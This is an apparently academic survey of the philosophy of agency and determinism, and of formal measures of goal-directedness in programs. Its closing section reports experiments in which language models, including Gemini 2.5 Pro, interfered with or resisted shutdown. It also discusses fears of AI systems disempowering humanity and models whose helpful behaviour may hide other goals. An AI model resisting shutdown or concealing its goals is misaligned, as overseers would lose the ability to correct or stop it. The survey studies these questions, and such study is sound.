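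The hare can settle its route in the same way. It hasn't committed itself to either side of the bush until noon, when it swerves left. That is a real change in the hare at noon, even if the state of the world at dawn guaranteed it. Step 3 of Steward's argument is true only if it is about the same kind of settling throughout. If that kind requires an open future, she needs a separate argument that acting requires one too. Clarke says that when he raised the problem at a conference in 2014, Steward replied that a later part of her book dealt with it, but he could not find the passage.

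Everyday talk of what is "up to" someone doesn't help Steward much either. Clarke and his wife have agreed that the route of their walks is up to her. When a student asks whether she may arrange her studies in a way the rules allow, he tells her it's up to her. He doesn't seem to be saying anything about determinism in either case. Clarke notes that Steward accepts something similar about "could", as in her example of the driver at the junction.

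### Agents that are more than their parts

Much of Steward's case is against the causal theory of action, which says that an action is a bodily movement caused in the right way by mental states such as beliefs and desires. On this theory, the hare acts even in a deterministic world, as long as its fear of the fox causes it, in the right way, to run.

It is hard to say what the right way is. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man on the other end of his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he lets go. His desire caused the movement, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. Steward knows of no definition of "the right way" that excludes every such case without assuming what it is supposed to explain. She also points out that we do many things with no obvious desire behind them, such as jiggling a foot or wandering about a room. In her view, the theory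 leaves out the agent, who must act before any intention can move a limb.

The two sides also disagree about whether an agent still acts when someone interferes with them. Suppose Gunnar plans to shoot Ridley, and a neurosurgeon has secretly put a device in Gunnar's brain that, if he hesitates, will give him an irresistible desire to shoot. He doesn't hesitate, so the device does nothing. Many philosophers conclude that Gunnar is responsible although he couldn't have done otherwise. Steward replies that if the device had taken over, the shooting would not have been Gunnar's action, so he could at least have failed to act. A causal theorist would say that it would still have been his action, because his own desire would have produced it. So we can't use the example to decide between the two theories.

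*Assessing the Argument for Agency Incompatibilism* (*Inquiry*, 2013) accepts Steward's case against the causal theory and against the idea that causation runs only from the parts of a thing to the whole. But it denies that either supports incompatibilism, since a compatibilist can also hold that an agent is more than the events inside it. It also argues that people ordinarily think of agents as causes, but not as settling matters in Steward's strong sense.

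I would be a mistake to treat an attack on one compatibilist theory as an attack on them all.

As Clarke points out, determinism implies nothing about what causes or actions are. There could be a world in which whole animals moved their own bodies, even though its laws allowed each animal only one movement at each moment.

In *Responses*, written for the same issue of *Inquiry*, Steward (2013) admits that compatibilism can take far more sophisticated forms than the one her book opposed. She is replying to Kim Frost, who explores an idea that goes back to Aristotle. On this view, an agent has the power to do something or not, and the agent's desire, not the circumstances alone, determines which. Steward asks why desire should be treated differently from the circumstances. A doctor with acute anxiety may be unable to work until it passes, so being free of anxiety seems to be one of the conditions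 he needs in order to work. If desire is just another condition, then the full set of conditions guarantees what he does, and his power is only one-way.

She suggests that desire is special because it often doesn't exist before the action. We see what someone did and conclude that they must have wanted to do it. This may be true of someone who absent-mindedly scratches their head, but it doesn't fit the rats in Dickinson's test, which stopped wanting the reward before they next had the chance to press the lever.

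Steward also offers an account of how a whole animal can affect its own parts. When a hare runs, its legs, lungs, heart and eyes all have to do the right things in the right order. We could explain each of these by earlier events in the hare's body, and those by earlier ones, but this would only replace one enormous coincidence with another. She compares Aristotle's story of a man who goes to a well just as some ruffians arrive, who kill him. Even if we can fully explain why he was there and why they were, their meeting may still be a coincidence. The parts of a running hare can't be working together by coincidence, so something at a higher level must coordinate them. Steward thinks the highest level is the animal itself.

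This is a good reason to mention the whole hare when we explain its run, but not a reason to think the future is open. Something can coordinate the hare's legs and lungs whether or not the past determined how it would do so.

### Anscombe's worry

In 1971, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe suggested something close to agency incompatibilism. She thought that human freedom required physical indeterminism, and that perhaps the intentional behaviour of other animals did too. In *Anscombe and Intentional Agency Incompatibilism (for human and animal agents)*, Erasmus Mayr (2022) looks for arguments for her suggestion and finds none convincing, at least for nonhuman animals.

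Anscombe argued in 1983 that if the particles that make up an animal follow deterministic laws, all the causation happens among the particles. Talk of the animal's perceptions and actions would then be only a convenient way of speaking, as Malcolm feared it would be if physiology were complete. Mayr replies that determinism requires only that earlier states of the particles guarantee later ones, so the causal chain between them could pass through a state of the whole animal.

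He illustrates this with an idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Suppose some small-scale properties fuse into a larger one and stop existing separately, as may happen in quantum entanglement. The fused property then causes whatever happens next, because the original properties are no longer there to cause it. Yet the original properties may have guaranteed both the fusion and its results.

Mayr adds that nothing so exotic is needed, because the hare's alarm can make the difference to whether it runs, whichever arrangement of particles produced the alarm, just as the target's redness did for the pigeon. To rule this out, Anscombe would also have to assume that only particles can help determine what particles do, which determinism doesn't imply.

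Mayr then considers two reasons for thinking that determinism would make an agent passive. One is that the agent would be a bystander, with nothing left to do. Mayr imagines bank robbers whose threats are so terrible that a clerk can't help opening the safe. The threats make it necessary that the safe opens, but only by making it necessary that the clerk opens it. If the clerk weren't there, the safe might stay shut. He would be a bystander only if the robbers had already entered the code themselves.

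The other reason is that the agent might be involved only as a victim, like someone who catches a virus. The infection needs a living body, but the patient doesn't bring it about. Mayr thinks the patient is passive because the main causes lie outside her, not because something determined that she would fall ill. Something is active to the extent that its own nature explains what happens. There are two signs of this:

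- in the same surroundings, the result need not have happened;
- in different surroundings, it might still have happened.

The fleeing hare passes both tests, because a tame hare might have sat still in front of the same fox, and this hare would also have run from a dog. A hare that a hawk is carrying off fails the first test, because almost any hare in those talons would move the same way. Both tests can be applied in a deterministic world, since they compare different hares and different surroundings.

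Steward might reply that the past also produced the hare's nature, so in the end everything came from outside the hare. But no animal gives itself its nature, even if the future is open. Steward herself says that we all get our principles and values from somewhere, and that requiring otherwise would be asking the impossible.

### Refuting determinism from the armchair

According to the *AJP Book Note* on Steward's book, she argues that agency is incompatible with determinism and then concludes that determinism is false. This looks suspicious, because whether the world is deterministic seems to be a question for physicists, not one that anybody should be able to answer by thinking about cats and mice. If physicists might still discover that determinism is true, agency incompatibilism seems to imply that they might discover that nobody has ever done anything.

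Steward replies that physics might one day tell us whether determinism is true, but she denies that only physics can. Determinism is a claim about all facts, including that her binoculars are broken and that there are no hedgehogs on Mars. Physicists could show that the past had fixed all of these only if the physical facts determine all the others. That may be so, but it is a metaphysical claim, which philosophers are entitled to dispute. She finds it preposterous that the laws of physics dictated stock market crashes rather than merely allowing them.

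In *Free Will: Helen Steward Interviewed by Stephen Law* (2023), Law offers an inductive argument for determinism. When a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers often find that another planet is pulling on it, and that this planet obeys the same laws. Perhaps, Law suggests, we should conclude that everything obeys them. Steward answers that planets are unusually orderly. If someone drops a $100 bill in St Mark's Square in Venice, nobody can predict exactly where it will land, even if they know the wind's speed and direction. This example, which she takes from Nancy Cartwright, shows that planets are a poor sample for conclusions about everything else. It doesn't show that the bill's path is undetermined, since a deterministic path can also be impossible to predict.

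Steward is right that nobody has shown the world to be deterministic. She also says that if physics put determinism beyond dispute, she would withdraw her claim that agency is essentially indeterministic rather than deny that there are agents. This is sensible, but it suggests that an open future isn't essential to our idea of an agent. Physicists kept the word "atom", which originally meant something indivisible, after they had split one. If we would do the same with "agent", then hares in a deterministic world can be agents.

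An open future raises a problem about luck. Suppose two hares are exactly alike and have the same past until one goes left and the other goes right. Nothing about either hare explains the difference, so it looks like luck. Stockdale (2024), in *Agency incompatibilism, luck, and intelligibility*, calls luck one of the most formidable obstacles for theories of free will that require indeterminism, and says that Steward acknowledges the problem and tries to solve it within her own theory. The problem may be less serious for her than for others, because she can allow that fear made it certain that both hares would run. Luck then affects only details such as which way they turn. But she locates the hare's contribution in those details, so she can't simply dismiss them.

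### Open choices and deterministic physics

Christian List (2022), in *Mechanical Choices*, proposes a middle position. He agrees with Steward that people have free will only if nothing has, in her term, "settled" their choices in advance. But he thinks choices can be unsettled even if physics is deterministic, because a system can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another.

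A small example shows how. Let A be the state of a hare that has seen a fox, is alarmed, and has open ground on both sides. Many exact arrangements of particles, or microstates, fit this description. Take two of them, a1 and a2, and suppose that the laws of physics give each of them exactly one successor:

| Microstate now | Next microstate | What happens at the hare's level |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | b1 | A is followed by B: the hare goes left |
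| a2 | c1 | A is followed by C: the hare goes right |

At the level of particles, nothing is open, because a1 always leads to b1 and a2 always leads to c1. At the level of the hare, A can lead to either B or C. List's own diagram has the same structure, with more states and six moments in time. He also gives the example of the weather, where a higher temperature makes a thunderstorm more likely but not certain, even if every air molecule follows deterministic laws.

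One could object that this openness is only ignorance, since the hare is really in a1 or a2, and anyone who knew which could say what it would do. List replies that physics, biology and psychology each have their own notion of what is possible, and that it would be arbitrary to count only the lowest level's. We don't think DNA or ecosystems are less real than electrons, so we shouldn't think higher-level possibilities are less real than physical ones.

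List also argues that we can't do without the agent's level of description. To explain why someone voted for a particular party, we suppose that she had several options, considered them, and chose one. Describing her as a collection of interacting cells would not explain her vote. Scientists accept that electrons exist because their best explanations need them and nothing else in science rules them out. List thinks we should accept agents with alternative possibilities for the same reason.

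He is right that "ignorance" is the wrong word. A can lead to B or C, and this is a fact about A that even someone who knew every particle in the hare would have to accept. But this hare is in a1, and with everything exactly as it was, it could not have gone right.

List rejects the more familiar compatibilist idea that someone could have done otherwise if she would have done so had she wanted to. He objects that we may have to go back to a different Big Bang to find a world in which she wanted to. His own view has a similar consequence, because the physical past would have to have been different for the hare to be in a2. The advantage of his view is that the past *as described at the hare's level* can stay the same. His view therefore falls between the narrow and broad methods of the last section.

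Openness of this kind is also very common. Suppose we say only that the predator in the toy world starts somewhere to the left of the clockwork prey. Two outcomes are then possible, since the prey escapes if the predator starts at some of these points but not at others. But the clockwork prey has no options. List therefore needs his argument about explanation to show what is special about agents.

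That argument may not show that an agent's choices are open, even at its own level. The prey that tries out moves in a small model of its world considers three options and goes left because the model predicts that the other two are worse. We can't explain this well without mentioning the options. Yet only one choice is possible given what the prey detects, what it is trying to achieve and how it compares moves. So an explanation may have to mention several options even if only one of them is a possible next step.

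Steward would have to change her own position to accept List's. Her definition of determinism covers facts at every level, so if the hare is in a1, something has already settled that it will go left. List can say that nothing at the hare's own level has settled it. Whether that is enough depends on which kind of settling acting requires, the question Clarke raised.

### Brincker on evolution and the Game of Life

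In *Evolution Beyond Determinism* (2015), Maria Brincker argues that Dennett's account of how freedom evolved fits badly with the deterministic worlds he uses to illustrate it. She accepts much of the account, and allows that freedom as he defines it may be compatible with determinism.

In Dennett's account, living things gain control of themselves gradually. One important step came when some simple cells invaded others and survived inside them, which eventually gave our cells their mitochondria. Brincker emphasises boundaries. A membrane separates a cell from its surroundings, so the cell can respond to some differences and ignore others. Animals also hide things from one another, and whether a fox can see a hare in long grass affects what both of them do next.

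Dennett said that the Game of Life has no "backstage". Its rule responds to the exact state of every cell at every step, so nothing is hidden from it. Gliders and eaters are patterns that we notice from outside, and the rule does not refer to them. Brincker doubts that this is a good model of a world where limited points of view make a difference. She also quotes Dennett's admission that nobody knows whether a two-dimensional world could be noisy enough for open-ended evolution but quiet enough for its working parts to survive.

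But a creature can lack information about its world even if the laws of that world operate on its complete state. The sensing prey doesn't respond to a predator five cells away, even though the rules of its world use every position. A Life pattern with a detector could have a limited point of view in the same way. Dennett's argument from avoidance also requires only that some deterministic world contains avoiders, so it doesn't matter if Life is a poor model of our world.

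Brincker instead proposes a world with no lowest level, in which things interact "all the way down" and the laws of nature may evolve. She thinks philosophers have overlooked this possibility because they assume that everything is either deterministic or a matter of chance. But evolving laws alone would not provide a third option, because there would still be only one possible future if the past fixed how the laws would change, and more than one if it didn't.

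Dennett says that our decisions are spread out over time and don't happen at an exact moment, yet his definition of determinism relies on the state of the whole world at an instant. Brincker suggests that there may be no such states. If so, determinism as Dennett defines it isn't true of our world. But that would not show that a hare couldn't escape from a fox in a world that was deterministic in his sense.

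## Formal tests for goals in deterministic programs

A computer program is a small deterministic world that anyone can inspect. Even a program that seems random usually relies on a pseudo-random generator, whose output is determined by a starting number called the seed. With the same seed and inputs, the program does the same thing every time, so an exact rerun is as uninformative as an exact replay of Austin's putt. But unlike someone studying a hare, a programmer can change one input and keep everything else the same.

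Since 2018, AI researchers have proposed several mathematical tests for whether a program has a goal. Most examine the program's policy, the rule that turns its inputs into actions, and none requires an open future. The researchers disagree about which facts matter and how much the answer depends on how someone describes the program.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's contrast between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. A device description states directly what a system does in response to each input. An agent description states a goal and assumes that the system usually does whatever would best achieve it, with some rate of error. An observer who starts out undecided between the two then calculates

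P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions assign to the actions the system took. M_d is the same average for the device descriptions. In the most general version, each extra bit of length halves a description's weight in the average.

A thermostat is again a borderline case, because its two descriptions are about equally short. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a much clearer case. It played well even without searching ahead. Its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

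But an observer can use "it wants to win" to predict a move only if they can work out which moves are good. A device description could include a program for working them out, together with the goal, so the agent description can be shorter by at most the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting computing time as well as length, which makes the agent description's advantage depend partly on how much computation the observer can do.

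"Agents and Devices" tested the idea on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions could react to the triangle's last move and to whatever was in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion rules. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1. It also favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. When the triangle ran in circles, the calculation overwhelmingly favoured a device.

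In another run, the triangle turned whenever it faced a wall, and the calculation classed it as a device. Orseau and colleagues remark that one may be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls. But avoiding walls wasn't on the list of goals, so the calculation only showed that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon. They give a better reason for calling it a device in words, which is that "when there is a wall in front, turn right" already explains everything it did.

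### Scoring a goal in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score that comes in degrees. They also started from Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict it. To calculate the score, one first picks out the system's decisions and a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, one then finds the most random policy that achieves it. These policies are the predictions that the goal supports, at every level of competence. The score measures how much better than chance the best of them predicts the actual policy π:

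MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". D is a decision, Pa_D is whatever directly influences it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The policy π′ ranges over the most random policies just described, and E_π is an average over the situations that arise under the actual policy. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits.

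Suppose a threat comes from the left or the right equally often, and a prey escapes if it moves the other way. Let U be 1 for escaping and −1 for being caught. The most random policies then flee with the same probability q whichever side the threat is on. If the actual prey flees in a proportion f of cases, its score is the largest value, over all q, of

f log₂ q + (1 − f) log₂ (1 − q) + 1.

The best q is always f itself. For a prey that flees 80% of the time, this gives 0.8 × (−0.32) + 0.2 × (−2.32) + 1, or about 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues do the same calculation for a mouse that goes towards cheese 80% of the time, and get 0.19 because they use natural logarithms.

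| Prey | Threat comes from | Flees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flees | either side | 100% | 1 bit |
| Usually flees | either side | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| Moves at random | either side | 50% | 0 |
| Always runs at the threat | either side | 0% | 1 bit |
| Always goes right | either side | 50% | 0 |
| Always goes right | left only | 100% | 1 bit |

The prey that always runs at the threat gets a full bit because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the score negative for anything that does worse than chance.

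The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to four. The best policy's score for reaching the target fell from 37.8 to 18.9 natural units (about 1.44 bits each). More policies do well at an easier task, so doing well is weaker evidence of trying. When they searched for the utility function that best predicted each policy, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the policies kept heading for the nearest target squares and that narrower goal was still hard to reach by accident.

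A low score can also result from poor abilities. Suppose a prey always runs from where it thinks the threat is, but bad eyesight makes it wrong one time in five. It escapes 80% of the time and scores 0.28 bits, although it always tries to escape. If we treat its decision as depending on what it sees rather than on the threat's true position, the score rises to 1 bit.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) deals with ability differently, by comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. Random performance scores 0, full use scores 1, and worse-than-random performance scores below 0. The short-sighted prey would score 1, and the prey that runs at the threat would score below 0. But this method requires first estimating the system's capabilities, and a score above 1 means the estimate was too low.

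### One history, many goals

The last row of the table matters most for the argument about determinism. If the threat always comes from the left, a prey that always goes right makes the same moves as one that flees, and both score 1 bit. The score can't separate them because it compares the goal only with chance, and "it always goes right" would beat chance by just as much.

The formula from *Agents and Devices* does compare the goal with a habit. Suppose that escaping is the only goal on the observer's list, and that a device can have a separate rule for threats from each side. Using the formulas from the balloon experiment, ten encounters give these results:

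| Ten encounters | M_g | M_d | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flees, five threats from each side | 1/11 | 1/36 | 77% |
| Always goes right, five threats from each side | 1/2,772 | 1/36 | 1% |
| Always goes right, every threat from the left | 1/11 | 1/11 | 50% |

In the last row, the observer ends up as undecided as at the start, which is correct. More encounters of the same kind would never change this.

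A single run is even less informative. If we fix the program's seed and present one threat from the left, the prey makes the same move every time. It flees in either 100% or 0% of cases, and both score a full bit. Even a prey whose moves come from a pseudo-random generator and have nothing to do with the threat gets this score. To get the correct score of zero for that prey, we have to run it with many seeds or many threats.

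A program's goal, like that of the sensing prey described earlier, shows in how the program's behaviour varies between runs. A history without that variation may not reveal the goal.

Varying the side of the threat doesn't remove every ambiguity. A prey that always flees may be trying to survive or only to get as far from the predator as it can. To tell which, we would need to test it where the two goals conflict, such as with a burrow close to the predator. The score also depends on which outcome we choose. Even with threats from both sides, the prey that always goes right scores 0 for escaping but a full bit for ending up on the right. MacDermott and colleagues accept that, given enough freedom in choosing utility functions, every deterministic policy has a maximal score with respect to its own actions. They therefore recommend measuring goals over things other than actions, such as where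 the system ends up.

They also admit that two almost identical policies can get very different scores. Policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of the run in different parts of the world, and the formula counts only the situations each policy reaches. They suggest that how behaviour changes under interventions might show which goals are true and which merely fit the situations reached so far.

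### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had already used interventions to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. By this definition, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three icy squares. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and stepping left gets it 30% of the time. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped three times out of four, these figures would swap. A mouse that wanted the cheese and knew about the change would start stepping left.

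The formal test distinguishes ordinary variables, such as the mouse's step, from "mechanisms", which specify how each variable depends on the others. The mechanism behind the step is the mouse's policy. Roughly, the step counts as a decision and getting the cheese as its goal if:

- the policy responds to changes in how the mouse gets the cheese, even when getting the cheese has no further effects;
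- the policy stops responding to those changes when the step no longer affects anything.

The mouse's position is not a goal by this test, because if its position made no difference to getting the cheese, the mouse's behavior would no longer depend on how slippery the ice was.

This is a stricter test than varying the side of the threat. The prey that always flees might have only one rule, "threat on the left, go right; threat on the right, go left". If its controls were swapped, so that the command to go right moved it left, it would run into the predator every time and never change its rule. It scored a full bit before the swap, but it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. The prey that tries out moves in a small model of its world would pass if the model included the swap.

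Kenton and colleagues also conclude that a thermostat is not an agent on its own. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. A trained program is generally not an agent either once its training has finished and its policy no longer changes. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently for a different heater, and training in a different world would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, and likewise the program together with its training.

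This reasonably explains where a simple system's goal came from, but it is a less convincing reason to deny that the finished system has a goal. A program that dodges every obstacle, including obstacles it never met in training, has a highly flexible policy even if it couldn't cope with swapped controls. A hare might not cope with swapped controls either, at least until it had time to learn.

Kenton and colleagues criticised *Agents and Devices* for considering only what a system actually does, so that it might mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. They added that a policy with a single two-way choice already has such a short description that citing a goal can't shorten it. MacDermott and colleagues objected that the 2022 test never specifies what makes a variable a mechanism. Whether the test finds an agent in the mouse example therefore depends on whether someone has labelled the mechanisms,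 although the causal facts are the same either way. They also preferred a score to a yes-or-no answer, but conceded that their score lacks the 2022 test's main advantage, which is that it covers situations the system hasn't met.

### A goal for every deterministic program

Any program can pass a test for having goals if the test doesn't restrict which goals count. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) considered which systems we can describe as pursuing a goal if we may choose both the goal and the system's beliefs. They combine the two in a "teleo-environment", an imaginary world that receives the system's actions, sends back sensor readings, and at each step registers either success or nothing. The system doesn't see the success signal. Its policy is optimal for that world if no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once.

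Every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, because all policies do equally well where success is impossible. Fewer policies are *uniquely* optimal, meaning that the goal and beliefs specify exactly what the system will do. McGregor, timorl and Virgo proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) that a policy can be uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic.

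The proof pairs each deterministic policy with a world in which a single departure from it makes success impossible, so that policy is the only optimal one there. A policy that sometimes chooses at random, however, is a mixture of deterministic policies. It can't do better than the best of them, so if it is optimal, other policies are too.

This reverses the usual worry about determinism, because a goal can completely specify a system's behaviour only if the behaviour is deterministic. But the result applies too widely to support Dennett, since it also covers the clockwork prey. The prey's moves are uniquely optimal for a creature that believes it will survive only if it moves at ticks 3 and 5 and stays still otherwise.

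McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of "no-go theorem" and direct it against the approach in *Agents and Devices*. If every system is optimal for some goal, optimality can't distinguish agents from other systems. This is a good objection to any test that treats all possible goals equally. It is weaker against a test that favours short descriptions, because describing a world made to fit the clockwork prey's timetable requires including the timetable, which is no simpler than describing the prey as clockwork. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet identify which attributions are better than others. They doubt that it would ever be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by its belief that it must act exactly as it does.

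The theorem also depends on comparing a policy with all others, including ones that need unlimited memory. Suppose a driver has to leave a road at the second of two exits but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Always leaving and never leaving both fail, but tossing a coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, and no other policy without memory does as well. So if we take a system's limits into account, a goal can sometimes specify random behaviour too.

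Another of their results shows that inferring beliefs from behaviour can mislead. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system has already succeeded after one step. If it has, action A would bring a second success, but if it hasn't, it needs action B. Since only one success counts, the best policy is B. The system therefore acts as if it were certain that it had not yet succeeded, even though it probably has.

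### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent always depends on a frame of reference. They start from four conditions for agency, and hold that each one requires an arbitrary choice:

- An agent has a boundary. But a person's stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, and a program's random-number generator may fall on either side of the line.
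- It is the source of its actions. On Kenton and colleagues' account, whether we find such a source depends on which variables we include in the model.
- It has a goal. But we could describe even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° as wanting the room at 20°.
- It adapts. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which looks adaptive, but as a rule it never changes.

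The last choice also affects the trained program. Suppose a program with a memory tests its controls at the start of each run and uses the results. It adapts to swapped controls, even though its complete rule for turning histories into actions stays the same.

Abel and colleagues base their argument about goals on a result about inferring rewards from behaviour. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any policy, so behaviour alone never determines the reward. The choice of reward still isn't arbitrary. A zero reward is consistent with every policy because it ranks no policy above another, so it predicts nothing and gets a MEG score of 0. Similarly, the broken thermostat's supposed goal adds nothing to the observation that its output never changes. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power might be a way of choosing between frames, and they describe their argument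 as philosophical, with a formal proof still to come.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) takes the relativity of agency further by defining an agent without reference to goals. Given a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations, an agent is any function from histories that end in an observation to probabilities of actions. An environment is any function from histories that end in an action to probabilities of observations. Swapping the two sets turns an agent into an environment and vice versa, so a fox and a hare can each be treated as part of the other's environment. The definition is useful for studying how two systems influence each other, but it also counts a rock with a sensor as an agent.

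*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. It extends this criticism to methods for finding goals inside a network. One such method trains a classifier to distinguish networks trained on sparse feedback from networks trained on dense feedback. It treats those trained on sparse feedback as goal-directed, which already assumes a definition of a goal.

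The definitions depend on description to different degrees:

| Source | Fact about the system | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | what it did | the possible descriptions and their weights |
| MacDermott and colleagues | its policy in the situations it meets | the variables, the possible goals and the range of situations |
| *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* | how well it performs | the task and the relevant capabilities |
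| Kenton and colleagues | how its policy would change if its actions had different effects | the variables, and whether to include the process that created it |
| McGregor and colleagues | its complete policy | the goal and beliefs to attribute |

Kenton and colleagues come closest to making agency a fact about the system, since whether a program would adapt if its controls were swapped doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. Orseau and colleagues explicitly define agency relative to an observer, and McGregor and colleagues treat it as an optional description of a system. Every definition in the table requires some choice of description.

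This concedes less than it seems to, because how well a model fits a system is a fact. Two people who choose the same variables, goal and range of threats will agree that the fleeing prey scores 1 bit and the prey that always goes right scores 0. If one of them chooses only threats from the left, both prey will score 1 bit, and the other person can accept that result too.

Different choices can also give compatible answers about how many agents there are. In a common design for learning programs, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed description contains two agents, since the actor aims for a high prediction from the critic and the critic aims to predict accurately. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) sets out when a simpler description validly summarizes a more detailed one. In this case, the summary contains a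 single agent that acts to get as much reward as possible.

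## Attributing goals to AI systems that seem to avoid outcomes

In 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research gave several AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Some interfered with the shutdown and kept working. It is natural to say of these models, as we would of the hare, that they avoided something because they wanted to survive. Whether that is right depends on whether a program can have goals at all and, if so, which goal these programs had.

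They were large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Engineers call such a model an agent when other software lets it run commands or use websites. They mean only that it can take actions, and they aren't taking sides in the dispute between Dennett and Steward.

### What each position implies for a program

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, then uses a random number to pick one. The number usually comes from a pseudo-random generator, so if the hardware repeats its calculations exactly, the model is as deterministic as any other program.

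For Dennett, this is no reason to deny that the model has goals. The test, as with his chess computer, is whether describing the model in terms of goals captures a pattern that other descriptions miss.

For Steward, a program whose every output is settled in advance can't be an agent, however flexible it is. She could accept that its behaviour is goal-directed but would deny that it is doing anything. Replacing its pseudo-random generator with a radioactive source wouldn't be enough to make it an agent, because she also requires an agent to have a body it can move, a point of view and some simple mental states.

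But engineers could build a robot with all of those and then swap its pseudo-random generator for a radioactive one. In practice, nobody could detect the swap from the robot's behaviour. If the swap turned the robot into an agent, the difference between acting and not acting would depend on a component that only supplies arbitrary numbers. If it didn't, Steward would have to explain what kind of indeterminism would make the robot an agent. She might answer that the openness must belong to the way the whole robot controls itself. That answer is consistent with the rest of her view, but it gives engineers no way to check whether they have built an agent.

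On List's view, an AI system has real options only if our best explanation of its behaviour has to treat it as choosing between them. In one experiment, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same instructions 1,000 times. The model accepted a shutdown immediately in 84% of the runs and did something else in the other 16%. Even if the random seed fixed what happened in each run, the instructions alone left both outcomes possible. That isn't enough to show that the model had real options, because pulling a slot machine's lever can also lead to either a win or a loss. A complete lower-level account of the model's behaviour exists, in terms of its billions of internal numbers, but it would no more explain why the model resisted a shutdown than an account of a voter's cells would explain her vote.

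### Whether the stance still works in new situations

Some people who apply Dennett's ideas to AI conclude that it is a mistake to ask whether a system "really is" an agent. They ask instead how well an observer can predict the system by treating it as one. This question has an objective answer once we specify what the observer knows. If a language model behaves like an agent, and nobody has any other way of predicting it that works as well, it is an agent, and how it works inside is secondary.

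People who fear that an advanced AI system will one day try to disempower humanity are predicting behaviour that nobody has seen. They expect it because they think the system will have the wrong goal. But if having a goal just means being predictable from the intentional stance, the goal seems to explain very little. Even if the stance has worked in every situation so far, none of those situations involved a catastrophe, so we still need a reason to expect it to work in one that does. That reason would have to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of the system's internal workings, trends across many systems, or the kinds of policy that training tends to produce.

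Defenders of the stance can reply that "reliably predictable" was always meant to cover new situations as well as past ones, so a good description of a system in terms of goals should hold in both. We can use facts about the system's design and training to judge whether the description will hold in new situations. On this view, those facts are evidence that the system has a goal, but they aren't part of what it means to have one.

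The reply succeeds as a defence of Dennett's definition, but the practical objection still stands. By that definition, the prey that always goes right isn't trying to escape, but nobody could learn this from a record in which every threat came from the left. Similarly, a model that has always been helpful may have been following some other rule that happened to give the same results.

### Measuring how language models pursue goals

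A goal attribution can hold up in some new situations and weaken in others, as a simple maze experiment shows. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to move to a goal square on grids between 7 and 15 squares wide. The model could see the whole grid, and its moves always had the same effects. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start with the goal. We would expect this if the model was heading for the goal rather than repeating moves that suited a particular layout.

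With a locked door and a key added, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. So "it wants to reach the goal square" describes the model well but incompletely. Perhaps keys attracted it because they nearly always matter in the texts it learned from.

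The researchers also looked for internal representations of the kind that Okasha thinks goal-directed animals have. They trained separate programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered plans several moves long and a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. After the model wrote out its reasoning, its internal activity contained less information about the overall layout and more about the next move.

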